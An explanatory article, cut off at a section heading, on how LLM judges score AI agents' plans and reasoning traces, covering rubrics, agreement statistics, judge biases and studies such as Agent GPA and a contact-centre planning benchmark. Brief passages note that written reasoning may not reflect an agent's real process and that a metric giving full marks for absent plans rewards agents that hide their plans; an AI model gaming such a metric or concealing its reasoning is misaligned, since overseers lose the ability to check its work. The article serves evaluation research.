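# Using LLM judges to score chain-of-thought reasoning in agent planning, and where the scores mislead

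## What is scored and how an LLM judge scores it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade text from another model. Developers adopted these judges in 2023 to compare chatbot answers, and now also use them to grade AI agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools or acting in an environment such as a web browser, a database or a simulated house. As they work, agents write out what they plan to do, why, and how they interpret the last reply, which produces more text than people can read. An LLM judge can read all of it and score every line if prompted to, but it is harder to know what the scores measure.

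### A mug, a sink and a shelf

Suppose an agent controls a robot in a simulated house, and its task is to find a mug, clean it and put it on a shelf. Before moving, it writes five steps and a sentence of reasoning for each:

1. Go to the kitchen counter. "People leave mugs on counters, so I will start there."
2. Pick up the mug. "The mug is beside the kettle."
3. Wash the mug in the sink. "The mug has to be clean."
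4. Carry the mug to the shelf. "The shelf is close to the sink, so the mug will be dry when it arrives."
5. Put the mug on the shelf. "That completes the task."

The five steps are the plan. The sentences beside them are the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before an answer or an action. After each action, the environment returns an observation, such as "on the counter there is a kettle, a plate and a mug". The record of reasoning, actions and observations is the trajectory. The outcome is whether the agent accomplished the task, which a program can check here by looking for a clean mug on the shelf in the final state of the simulated house. A process score grades how the agent reasoned or acted along the way.

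Two of the five sentences are bad. The agent wrote step 2 before it had seen the kitchen, so it had no grounds for saying the mug was beside the kettle. And a short walk from the sink is, if anything, a reason to expect the mug to arrive wet. But the run still succeeds if there happens to be a mug beside the kettle and a slightly wet mug is acceptable.

### Why grade the reasoning as well as the result

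So an agent can succeed by luck, and the outcome alone will not reveal it. In a kitchen where the mug is in a cupboard, the same agent's habit of asserting locations may make it fail. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, makes the general point that a correct answer does not imply correct reasoning.

A failed outcome shows that something went wrong but not what. If the shelf is empty at the end of the run, the agent may have searched the wrong room, dropped the mug, or stopped after washing it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) argues for this reason that final-answer accuracy gives little help in diagnosing or debugging a model. The paper also raises a concern about familiarity. A model that has seen ten thousand problems of one type may solve the next by completing a pattern, while a model that has seen only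 three would have to work it out, and both get the same mark for the answer.

Often there is no final state to check. An agent that drafts a market analysis or plans a house move has no equivalent of the simulator's record of where the mug is. A judge can also grade a plan before the agent starts carrying it out, which matters if the actions are expensive or hard to undo.

The reasoning an agent writes beside an action may not reflect the computation that produced the action. Nwadike and colleagues therefore distinguish a reasoning trace's faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects the process that led to the answer, from its soundness. A judge that reads only the text can assess soundness much better than faithfulness.

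### One judge call, from prompt to number

An LLM judge consists of a model, its settings, a system prompt with standing instructions, and a grading prompt, according to *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* on Google's Chrome for Developers site. The most important setting here is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each word is. *Build an expert judge*, from the same site, recommends a temperature of 0 for consistency. It also recommends giving the judge the exact rubric (the written criteria and score levels) that human experts used on the same material, along with a few of their graded samples.

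For the mug, the grading prompt would contain the task, the actions available to the robot, the text to grade, the rubric and the reply format. The choice of text affects what the judge can check. It can tell whether there is a mug beside the kettle from the whole trajectory, but not from the plan alone. However, the trajectory may also show that the mug reached the shelf, and knowing this could bias the judge's assessment of the reasoning.

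Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) published a complete prompt of this sort in *ASTER*. They trained small models to solve competition mathematics by writing and running Python code, and used GPT-5 to judge how the models worked. The judge receives the complete trajectory and is told to disregard whether the final answer is correct. It gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 on five scales: tool planning, computational modelling (how well the code captures the mathematics), error diagnosis and recovery, efficiency of tool use, and overall quality. Each scale has anchors, which describe what earns a given score. The middle column below paraphrases the anchors for tool planning, and the right-hand column applies them to the mug.

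| Score | Anchor for tool planning in *ASTER* | A mug agent at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No visible plan; any tool use is a reaction or an accident | Wanders about until it meets a mug |
| 3–4 | Weak grasp of the goal; planning starts only after failures | Searches the bedroom twice, then writes down where mugs might be |
| 5–6 | Part of a plan, without some key steps or dependencies | Plans to fetch and shelve the mug, leaves out the washing |
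| 7–8 | An explicit plan of several steps, with tool use foreseen and in order | Writes the five steps above |
| 9–10 | Expert foresight, with fallbacks and checks | Adds a cupboard to try if the counter is bare, and inspects the mug before shelving it |

On this scale the five-step plan would probably earn a 7, because it is explicit and in order but has no fallback. The imagined mug and the theory about drying don't lower its score, since no anchor on the scale concerns them. A judge could follow the rubric perfectly and still overlook both faults.

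Many grading prompts also require a written justification, such as "step 2 asserts a location that the agent has not observed", though the published *ASTER* prompt requires only scores. Lee and Hockenmaier count justifications as an advantage of LLM judges, which they call critic models, over classifiers that return a bare number, although the text takes time to generate. A justification helps reveal when a judge has misread the rubric, but it is weaker evidence of why the judge chose the score. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had judges audit whether applications followed their instructions and found that the verdicts were over 99% consistent across runs while the written justifications varied.

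If the judge grades step by step, the step scores have to be combined into one. Suppose the mug plan's steps score 8, 3, 9, 4 and 9. The mean is 6.6 and the minimum is 3. If 5 is a pass, three of the five steps pass, so the plan scores 60%, or fails outright if every step must pass. Each rule reflects a different view of what makes a plan good. Averaging lets a good step make up for a bad one, so it can hide a fatal mistake in a long trajectory. Forty-nine steps at 9 and one at 1 still average 8.84.

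Zhang and colleagues let the judge decide how to combine the scores, warning that the overall score is not the average of the others. The judge can then consider how the parts fit together, but the overall score is hard to trace. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how far a judge's own rubric scores explain its overall verdict. They found that judges depart from their rubrics, which leaves part of the verdict without a stated basis.

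In one respect, the *ASTER* scores also failed to match the models' accuracy. The judge scored every model that began with example trajectories higher than a model that went straight to trial-and-error training. But two of the higher-scored models, whose examples contained few tool calls, ended up no more accurate than the one without examples.

### The survey's four criteria, applied to the mug

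Tool planning is one of dozens of criteria in use. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria for reasoning traces into four groups, and the mug plan scores differently on each.

Factuality is whether the facts in a step are supported by a reliable source. Groundedness is the narrower case where the task supplies those facts. If a document gives Einstein's birth year as 1879 and the reasoning uses 1789, the step is ungrounded. Step 2 of the mug plan is also ungrounded, because nothing the agent had received placed a mug beside the kettle. Step 1 relies on background knowledge about where people leave mugs. It seems fine, though Lee and Hockenmaier note that common-sense claims like this are still hard to verify.

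In the survey, a step is valid if it contains no logical errors. Under one common definition, a valid step follows from the steps before it, or at least does not contradict them. Step 4 is invalid because carrying a mug a shorter distance does not make it dry faster.

A step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it needs. The survey's example of a failure is a line that adds 42 to 16 when no earlier line explains the 42. The mug plan's order is coherent because the agent picks the mug up before washing it and washes it before shelving it. If steps 2 and 3 were swapped, the agent would try to wash a mug it isn't holding. Even in the original order, a strict judge might mark step 2 down for coherence too, since no earlier step established where the mug was and, under the survey's criteria, a step can fail in several ways at once. Coherence is the most subjective of the four criteria.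 Human annotators of one set of science explanations treated the line "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary, while annotators in another project treated it as unnecessary.

Utility is whether a step contributes to the right final result. It can be measured by checking whether the step belongs to a known solution, or by letting the agent continue from that point many times and counting how often it succeeds. If eight of ten continuations after step 2 end with a clean mug on the shelf, the estimated value at that point is 0.8. The second method scales well because it only requires checking the final result, with no human grading of steps. All five steps of the mug plan are useful in the kitchen described.

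Only utility depends on the outcome. A judge can score the other three criteria without knowing where the mug ended up, and the plan above fails two of them but still succeeds. A plan that is factual, logical and coherent, as far as anyone could tell in advance, can also fail because the tap turns out to be broken. Narrower criteria, such as specificity (how closely the reasoning fits the situation) and redundancy (how much of it is unnecessary), need not track success either.

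### Reliability and validity

"Validity" has a second meaning, which matters more when evaluating LLM judges. A score is valid in this sense if it measures what people take it to measure, here good reasoning or likely success. The survey's criterion can be called "logical validity" to avoid confusion. A score is reliable if repeated runs, or different judges, give the same result. *Reliability*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI evaluation, defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the systems under test, rather than from things like the wording of a prompt or the choice of rater.

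A judge can give the same verdict every time it is asked without measuring the quality of a plan, for example by always picking the first of two answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models, with about 541,000 judgements in all, mostly on pairwise comparisons, in which the judge sees two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of the judges tested for consistency. It also had the worst position bias of all 21. When the researchers presented each pair in both orders, the share of wins for the answer in position A was 19 percentage points away from the 50% that an unbiased judge would show.

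Many LLM judges are unreliable. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports low agreement between ratings from the same judge with the same prompt, on tasks such as grading summaries from 1 to 5. Turning off random sampling makes the judge give the same rating each time, but in those experiments it also lowered agreement with human graders. The standard advice to set the temperature to 0 may therefore make scores more reliable but less valid. Running the judge several times and averaging the scores is slower, but it shows how much they vary.

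A judge that is accurate on one kind of material may not be accurate on another. In Norman and colleagues' study of 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Agent plans and trajectories differ from chatbot answers even more than JudgeBench's material does.

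### The statistics

Five statistics cover nearly everything that people report about judges.

Pearson correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. For example, suppose a judge gives four plans scores of 4, 6, 7 and 9, and success is recorded as 1 and failure as 0. If only the two higher-scoring plans succeed, r is 0.83. If only the two middle plans succeed, r is 0, and the scores have no linear relation to success. Adding two points to every score would not change r, because correlation ignores the overall level of the scores.

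For verdicts such as pass and fail, the obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which judge and human agree. That number can deceive, and Chrome for Developers explains how with a test set in which 90% of the items deserve a pass. A lazy judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

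Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each passed or failed plans at random, at their usual rates. If the experts fail 10 of 100 plans, a judge that passes every plan has a chance agreement of 90% with them and a kappa of 0. A second judge that fails 12 plans, 6 rightly and 6 wrongly, also agrees with the experts on 90 plans. Its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or 80.4%, so its kappa is 0.49.

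Comparing kappa with raw agreement can mislead if the two are calculated on different items. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on MT-Bench by kappa, had 84.9% raw agreement with human experts there and a kappa of 0.51. Most of the gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people had called ties. They attribute it to chance agreement, which they put at about one third for MT-Bench's three labels (A, B or tie), but at that rate 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77.

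Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, and it works for any number of raters and for numerical scales, where 7 against 8 is a smaller disagreement than 7 against 2. It is 1 minus the average disagreement between scores of the same item divided by the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole set. Suppose three runs of a judge give one plan 7, 8 and 7 and another plan 3, 2 and 3. If disagreement is measured by squared difference, alpha is 0.95, because scores of the same plan differ far less than scores of different plans. If the runs instead give the first plan 7, 3 and 5 and the second 4, 6 and 5, alpha is −0.25, and the scores are useless for telling the plans apart.

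Recall and precision apply to judges that detect faults. Recall is the share of real faults that the judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The second judge above flagged 6 of the 10 bad plans, so its recall is 60%. Only 6 of its 12 flags were correct, so its precision is 50%. The lazy judge has a recall of 0.

Lenient judges are common. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study by AICET at the National University of Singapore, covers 14 models that recognised over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of incorrect ones. Judges can also raise too many false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the judges that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. At first, only 0.6% of their flags identified real problems. The team made the rubrics less strict, chose a judge model for each check separately, and ran each judge several times,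 raising a flag only if every run failed the output. Precision rose to 49%. The judges still caught every case in a test set of egregious failures that the team had invented, but this result does not show how many subtler failures the new settings miss.

### Known biases

In October 2026 Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google warns that judges may favour longer answers, change their verdict when the options are reordered, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and score the output of related models too highly. Google also warns that judges may miss errors and show a halo effect, in which polished writing raises scores on unrelated criteria.

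Formatting may be the worst of these biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judge models and measured style biases between 0.10 and 0.76, mostly in favour of text with headings and bullet points over plain prose. Position bias, which comes from the order of the answers, never exceeded 0.04. Norman and colleagues found larger position biases in several models, so it is still worth checking each judge for position bias.

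The two studies measured length bias differently and got different results. Norman and colleagues compared verdicts with differences in length across the ordinary answers in MT-Bench and found almost no correlation, at most 0.01 for any judge. Soumik used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, which isolates length much better, and found a clear preference for longer answers in three models (0.24 to 0.44), a slight preference for shorter ones in Claude Sonnet 4 and almost none in GPT-4o. Neither study used agents' trajectories, whose lengths can vary far more than those of chatbot answers, so a developer cannot assume that length is harmless there.

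Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that LLM judges of search results were significantly biased towards rankings that other LLMs had produced. Google's warning concerns a narrower bias, towards output from the judge's own model family. This matters for agents because a developer may well use one company's models for both the agent and the judge.

As remedies, Google suggests running at least two different models on the same output and, to counter the halo effect, using a separate judge for each criterion.

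## Splitting the judgement into separate metrics

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already tried Google's remedy for the halo effect, a separate judge for each criterion, on AI agents. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* divides the grading of a trajectory among several judges, each looking for one kind of fault. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. The team, from the data company Snowflake and Stanford University, holds that agents fail where these three meet, for example when a plan does not suit the goal or the actions depart from the plan. One judge looking for every fault at once would probably miss many. Even the strongest models had scored only 11% on TRAIL, a set of agent trajectories in which experts have marked the errors, when they had to locate and classify the errors in one pass.

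### Seven metrics for one trajectory

The framework has seven metrics. The right-hand column applies them to the agent with the mug.

| Metric | What the judge grades | How the mug agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal fulfilment | Whether the agent's actions satisfied the user's goal | The shelf is empty at the end |
| Plan quality | Whether the plan is the best route to the goal with the tools available | The plan leaves out the washing |
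| Tool selection | Whether the agent chose the most suitable tool for each subtask | It wipes the mug with a cloth, although there is a sink |
| Plan adherence | Whether the actions carry out the plan, step by step | It plans to wash the mug but shelves it dirty |
| Tool calling | Whether the agent's inputs to tools are valid and it reads the outputs correctly | It issues "pick up" without naming an object |
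| Logical consistency | Whether each step rests on earlier information and respects the agent's instructions | It asserts that the mug is beside the kettle before seeing the kitchen |
| Execution efficiency | Whether the agent wasted or repeated actions, whatever its plan was | It walks to the counter and back three times |

An agent that follows a plan with no washing step should score high on adherence and low on plan quality. One that finds the mug after an hour of wandering can get full marks for goal fulfilment but few for efficiency. Efficiency can also be scored for agents that never write a plan. The published tests cover six of the metrics but leave out goal fulfilment, the one closest to the outcome.

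### The plan-quality prompt

The plan-quality judge gives a score from 0 to 3. It first looks for a section labelled as a plan, then for planning in the agent's reasoning or to-do list. If it finds neither, it must reply that it cannot find a plan. It may not reconstruct one from the agent's actions. If it finds a plan, it copies the plan out in full and lists the flaws before giving a score.

To earn a 3, a plan must break the task into clear, feasible and necessary steps, with just enough detail to carry them out. The judge also compares the steps with the tools the agent had. A plan loses marks if it relies on a tool that doesn't exist, overlooks a better one, or looks up something the user had already supplied. A plan scores 0 if it misses the goal, omits critical steps or rests on fabricated reasoning. A judge with this rubric could therefore mark down the imagined mug beside the kettle,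 which the *ASTER* anchors did not cover. Scores of 1 and 2 share one description, so the judge must choose between them without guidance.

The prompt forbids the judge from mentioning the execution when it grades the initial plan, and calls doing so "an immediate failure of your task". A judge that considers the outcome may be grading luck. Plan adherence also already covers whether the agent followed its plan. If plan quality covered this too, one skipped step would lower both scores, and a developer could not tell whether the planning or the execution needed work.

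However, the judge still receives the whole trajectory, including the ending it is instructed to disregard. Cutting the text off after the plan would be safer. Jia and colleagues do not report whether the scores change when the ending is removed.

Replanning is an exception to the rule. If the agent writes a new plan partway through, the judge uses the preceding tool outputs and errors to identify what triggered the change, then grades the new plan as a response to that trigger. Suppose the agent finds only a kettle and a plate on the counter. A new plan that gives this as the reason to search the cupboard would score well, while repeating the old plan could score 0. The prompt includes a real case in which an agent failed at the first two steps of its plan and then produced an "updated" plan identical to the original.

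Each judge's prompt has a fixed part and a custom part. The fixed part defines the metric and its score levels, which are meant to stay the same for every agent. The custom part describes how the agent under test works, gives one or two human-labelled errors as examples, and sets a template for the reply. For the agent in TRAIL's web-research tasks, it explains that a manager plans the work and hands subtasks to a search agent, which replans after up to four steps. A developer with a new agent should then only have to replace the custom part, and a plan-quality score of 3 should still mean the same thing. Other systems write new criteria for every task and score each turn against them.

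### What the six judges caught

The main test used trajectories from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools to answer. Jia and colleagues used 58 of TRAIL's 117 GAIA trajectories for development and held back the other 59, which contain 281 errors marked by experts. Human annotators assigned each error to one or more of the metrics. They then checked by hand whether a judge had identified the error and whether the judge had cited the right step. All the judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

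Together the six judges identified 267 of the 281 errors (95.0%) and localised 241 (85.8%). The single judge that TRAIL's creators designed did best with a description of the agent in its prompt, identifying 154 errors (54.8%) and localising 138 (49.1%). Without the description it identified 151 and localised 87, so the description helped it locate errors but barely helped it identify them. The six judges' lead over the single judge was largest for low-impact errors, of which they found 80.7% and it found less than 30%.

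The paper attributes the gain to splitting the judgement, but the six judges had other advantages. Together they made six passes over each trajectory, and the total includes every error any of them found. Their prompts also contained example errors, which the researchers did not add to the single judge's prompt. Running the single judge six times and pooling its findings would show how much of the gain comes from the extra passes, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

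The individual judges differ a lot. Agreement in this table is the share of trajectories on which the judge and the human gave the same score, counting scores of 1 and 2 as the same. Alpha measures how consistent a judge's scores are over five runs.

| Judge | Labelled errors | Recall | Precision | Agreement with human | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 140 | 82.9% | 76.3% | 88.1% | 0.732 |
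| Tool calling | 128 | 96.9% | 87.9% | 72.5% | 0.878 |
| Execution efficiency | 119 | 93.3% | 76.0% | 35.6% | 0.934 |
| Tool selection | 104 | 97.1% | 64.7% | 86.8% | 0.907 |
| Plan adherence | 65 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 86.4% | 0.827 |
| Plan quality | 14 | 71.4% | 37.0% | 69.5% | 0.628 |

Average agreement with humans is 73.1%. The paper puts the average alpha at 0.77, though the six values it lists average 0.82. These averages obscure the result for execution efficiency, whose judge was the most consistent of the six but agreed least with people. It matched the human score 35.6% of the time, about what random guessing among three levels would achieve. On the original scale, it was within one point of the human score for 94.9% of trajectories, but it tended to score lower. Jia and colleagues suspect that it takes marks off for errors unrelated to efficiency, a mistake it would be making consistently.

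An appendix reports a kappa of 0.76 for the efficiency judge on the same test set. Ordinary kappa cannot exceed raw agreement on the same scores, so the 0.76 must come from different scores or from a weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses.

The researchers also tried two of the judges, logical consistency and execution efficiency, on 17 trajectories from Snowflake's own data-analysis agent. For this test, they used different custom instructions, which focused on whether the agent's database query matched what the user wanted. Agreement with humans averaged 82.3%, and the efficiency judge matched the human on 15 of the 17 trajectories. The judges' findings also led to changes in the agent's design, which is some evidence that they were useful.

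### What counts as a false alarm

A judge that flagged every step would catch every error, so the 95.0% means little without a count of false alarms. The paper reports precision for each judge, and it is poor for plan quality. The plan-quality judge found 10 of the 14 errors but raised 27 flags, 17 of them wrong. It did better on the development trajectories, with a precision of 68.2% and a recall of 88.2%.

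Jia and colleagues argue that the true precision is higher, because TRAIL's experts missed some errors and a judge's flag on one of those counts as a false alarm. But the plan-quality judge's score appears to cover only errors the experts had labelled, so its false alarms would not include any they missed. Its reported accuracy of 92.5% is 260 out of 281, made up of the 10 errors it caught and 250 that belonged to other metrics and that it rightly left unflagged. The remaining 21 are its 17 wrong flags and 4 misses. The paper also breaks precision down by the severity of the error, and only labelled errors have a severity.

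So a false alarm here seems to be a real error that the annotators had assigned to a different metric. If the judge flags a correct step, that complaint isn't counted. The precision figures therefore measure how well each judge sticks to errors under its own metric, not how often the judges report errors that don't exist, which was the problem at MagicSchool. There is also no precision figure for the six judges together.

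### Tuning the plan-quality judge

Plan quality had the lowest recall, precision and alpha of the six metrics, and the researchers tried to improve its prompt automatically, using one program to raise recall and another to raise consistency.

GEPA, the program used for recall, has a language model analyse a prompt's mistakes and rewrite the prompt. With only the fixed definition, the plan-quality judge caught 33.3% of the labelled errors. Adding the hand-written custom part raised that to 52.4%, and the GEPA prompt reached 76.2%. The test set has only 14 plan-quality errors, so the improvement over the hand-written prompt is from about 7 errors to about 11, averaged over three runs. For these comparisons another LLM, a "meta-judge", decided whether the judge had found each error. Human checkers had given the same hand-written prompt a higher score, 71.4%, so the choice of checker affects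 the result nearly as much as the tuning does.

Under GEPA's rewritten prompt, a plan is flawed if it describes what to do without naming the tool that will do it. "Retrieve the commit history from GitHub" is a flawed step, and "Use search_agent to find GitHub commit history" is a better one. The descriptions of scores 1 and 2 now mention missing tool names. One of the example errors in the hand-written prompt was a plan that named no tools, so GEPA may well have picked up what TRAIL's annotators tended to mark. This criterion is useful for an agent that doesn't search unless its plan includes an instruction to do so. But GEPA changed the definition of a good plan, which was supposed to stay fixed, so a 2 from the tuned judge no longer means the same as a 2 from the original judge or from one tuned on another agent.

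To raise consistency, the researchers used OpenEvolve, which has a language model generate variants of a prompt and keeps those that do best on a chosen measure, in this case a low standard deviation in the judge's scores over repeated runs. Alpha for plan quality rose from 0.628 to 0.814, and the average standard deviation fell by more than half. The successful prompts had more detailed score levels, which left the judge fewer borderline cases.

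Low variance alone would be a bad target, because a judge that gave every plan a 2 would have none. The rise in alpha rules out that problem, since alpha also depends on how much scores differ between trajectories. But a judge could still consistently apply the wrong standard, as the efficiency judge seems to. For the new prompt, the paper reports alpha and standard deviation, but neither recall nor agreement with humans, so there is evidence that the judge is more consistent but not that it is more accurate. The gain in recall came from a different prompt, and the paper does not show a single plan-quality prompt that improves both recall and consistency.

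Results on coding tasks suggest that the two aims can conflict. On trajectories from SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix issues in real software projects, GEPA raised the tool-calling judge's recall from 70.8% with the fixed definition alone to 84.7%, but the judge's alpha fell from 0.829 to 0.539. OpenEvolve then raised alpha to 0.743. This 38% gain is the paper's largest improvement in consistency, but it recovers only part of the earlier loss.

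The researchers checked the plan-quality scores against labelled errors and against human scores for the same metric, but not against whether the agent answered the GAIA question correctly. Plan-quality flags were almost unrelated to flags from the other five judges, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.15, and the researchers conclude that the metric captures a separate kind of failure. That may be right, but plan-quality errors were rare and the judge was noisy, which would also keep the correlations low. Other researchers later reused the rubric on household tasks, where they could compare its scores with task success.

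### Two verdicts on the same contact-centre plans

A better test of splitting keeps the model and the criteria the same and varies only the number of prompts. Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026) ran such a test in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, on a narrower kind of plan. Their benchmark, from Observe.AI, consists of questions a manager might ask about calls to a contact centre, such as what customers are most unhappy about in refund calls longer than 30 minutes. A model answers by writing a plan for three tools: one queries a database, one searches call transcripts, and one is a language model that combines the results. Each step lists the earlier steps it depends on, so that independent steps can run at the same time. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the plan before it runs and can compare it with a human-checked reference plan.

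The criterion-by-criterion evaluator has seven separate prompts and gives up to 100 points:

- 20 for choosing tools that can do what each step asks of them
- 20 for correct format, including the numbered placeholders through which a step refers to earlier results
- 15 for steps simple enough to carry out in one tool call
- 15 for a plan that would fully answer the question if every step worked
- 10 for correct dependencies between steps
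- 10 for avoiding redundant work
- 10 for "tool-usage completeness", which means consulting both the database and the transcripts when both have something to offer

For six of the seven, the score is essentially the share of steps without a fault.

To test the judge, the researchers took three versions of the plan for each of 80 questions and checked whether it ranked them as humans had. With one prompt per criterion, it got between 79% and 97% of the comparisons right, depending on the criterion. With all seven criteria in one prompt, the same model got between 43% and 68%. This is better evidence for splitting the judgement than the Agent GPA results, because a judge cannot improve its rankings just by raising more flags. The percentages may overstate the judge's accuracy, since the researchers had also tuned their judges on those 80 questions.

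They also built a whole-plan evaluator, which makes one call and counts how many steps match the reference plan. Precision here is the share of the candidate's steps that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's steps that appear in the candidate. The judge combines them into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A plan with an F1 above 95% is rated "Extremely Good" and one above 85% "Very Good", and these two tiers make up the top grade, A+. The scale runs down through "Good" (above 75%) and "Acceptable" (above 60%) to "Extremely Bad". A step matches only if it has the same intent, tool, placeholders and dependencies as the step in the reference. This standard is demanding for short plans. If both plans have four steps and three of them match, F1 is exactly 75%, so the plan is only "Acceptable".

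The two evaluators put different models first. Of 14 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest total metric score, 84.8%, and o3-mini had the largest share of A+ plans, 49.75%. Those figures come from different versions of the planning prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best score came when the prompt included "lineages", examples of plans improving through successive corrections, while o3-mini did best without them. But the two evaluators disagree just as much when every model has the same prompt. These are some of the results without lineages:

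| Model | Total metric score (of 100) | A+ plans | Format (of 20) | Tool-usage completeness (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 19.8% | 17.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 41.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.8 | 5.6% | 16.3 | 8.5 |
| o3-mini | 74.1 | 49.75% | 12.3 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.8 | 0% | 9.0 | 8.8 |

o3-mini ranked 13th out of 14 by total metric score, behind Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model that almost never produced an A+ plan. The total also barely separates the better models. Eight of them scored between 81 and 84, though their shares of A+ plans ranged from 16% to 41%.

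Much of the disagreement comes from what each evaluator gives credit for. The metric evaluator gives points for properties of the steps, such as valid format or a suitable tool, even if the plan differs from the reference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could therefore keep most of its points on plans that matched few of the reference's steps. Format accounts for more than half of its 9-point lead over o3-mini, and tool-usage completeness for most of the rest. The evaluators also summarise their results differently, with one averaging points over all plans and the other counting how many plans meet a high standard. A model that alternates between excellent plans and badly formatted ones would do better on the count than on the average.

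This doesn't fully explain o3-mini's lead. A step with a wrong placeholder should not match the reference either, so format errors should have hurt o3-mini under both evaluators. The published averages don't show whether its errors were concentrated in a minority of plans or the whole-plan judge overlooked some of them. The choice of weights doesn't explain the discrepancy, since o3-mini stays near the bottom when all seven criteria count equally. A simple bias of Claude judges towards Claude models doesn't explain it either, because Claude Sonnet 4 judged both contests. The choice of judge does affect the rankings, though. When Nathan and colleagues repeated the metric evaluation with GPT-5 on 50 questions per model, the two judges' rankings of the 14 models had a correlation of 0.60. That leaves room for models to move several places, although Nathan and colleagues call their conclusions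 robust.

Some evidence suggests that the whole-plan judge did not always follow its own rules. In the paper's worked example, a two-step plan for the refund question gets 81.5%, or "Good". But the final reference plan has four steps, so even if both of the candidate's steps matched, its recall would be 50% and its F1 at most 67%, which is "Acceptable". The judge does both the matching and the arithmetic, and no program checks the calculation. Such errors may be uncommon, since the judge gave the same label as the human annotators on 73 of the 80 validation plans.

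Neither evaluator runs the plans. In a separate study of 200 questions, Nathan and colleagues did run them, and had another LLM judge choose the best final answer, with ties allowed. Answers based on the human-checked plans were among the best for 58.7% of the questions, compared with 42.75% for answers from the existing system with no explicit plan and 33.3% for answers based on LLM-written plans. The researchers take this as support for a positive correlation between plan scores and answer quality. The result shows that the human-checked plans are worth imitating, but because it compares plans from two sources, it does not test whether the higher-scoring of two LLM-written plans leads to a better answer. The judge also had no correct answers to check against, and was told to disregard whether the numbers in an answer were right. On 100 real customer questions, LLM-written plans beat the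 system with no plan by 66% to 51%, so the value of having a plan depended on the questions.

### Full marks for a missing plan

Llama 3.2 1B has the highest tool-usage completeness score of all 14 models (last column of the table), even though it is the weakest planner by every overall measure. The likely reason is a rule in the judge's prompt. If the reference plan queries both the database and the transcripts for the same question, a plan that queries only one of them loses marks for completeness, but a plan that skips the question and queries neither gets full marks.

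The same kind of fault affects the whole *Plan Quality* metric in DeepEval, a widely used open-source framework for testing LLM applications. According to the current documentation, an LLM first extracts the user's task and the agent's plan from the trajectory, then scores from 0 to 1 how well the plan suits the task. If the trajectory neither states nor implies a plan, "the metric passes by default with a score of 1". A newer mode, which replaces the LLM with a specialised judge model called Jev, has the same default.

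A run with no stated plan scores 1, because it would be unfair to fail an agent for not planning a one-step task. But a perfect plan also scores 1, so an average can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose an agent states a plan in 40 of 100 runs and those plans score 0.5 each. The average is 0.8. If the developer then changes the prompt so that the agent stops writing plans, the average rises to 1, so tuning an agent to raise this score rewards it for hiding its plans.

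DeepEval does warn in its FAQ that unexpected perfect scores usually mean the trajectory doesn't expose the planning steps, but a developer who sees only a dashboard of averages could easily miss that. Jia and colleagues handled this better. They left out plan quality and plan adherence for the two agents that did not show their plans, the coding agent in their SWE-bench trajectories and Snowflake's data agent. DeepEval users can do the same by counting the runs with no plan separately and averaging only the rest.

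## Scoring every turn against task-specific rubrics

Jia and colleagues kept each metric's definition fixed so that a score would mean the same thing for every agent. But a fixed definition has to be general, so the judge must work out what a good step looks like in each task. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every task its own rubric.

ClawTrack, a benchmark from the Chinese company Meituan, has 320 tasks in eight domains, including finance, travel and legal work. Agents carry out the tasks with simulated email, calendar and shopping services that return the same data every time. The team tested 21 models in more than 16,000 trials, three per task for each model. Twenty of the models took the 229 text-only tasks, and eleven took the 91 tasks that involve images, video or similar material.

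Each trial gets two scores between 0 and 1. The task score covers the outcome, with 80% of the weight on completing the task and 20% on recovering from tool errors. An unsafe action, such as an unauthorised deletion, sets the task score to zero. The process score covers how the agent worked in each turn, which is one round of thought, action and observation. A trial passes only if its task score is at least 0.75 and its process score at least 0.60.

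### From 40 expert rubrics to 320

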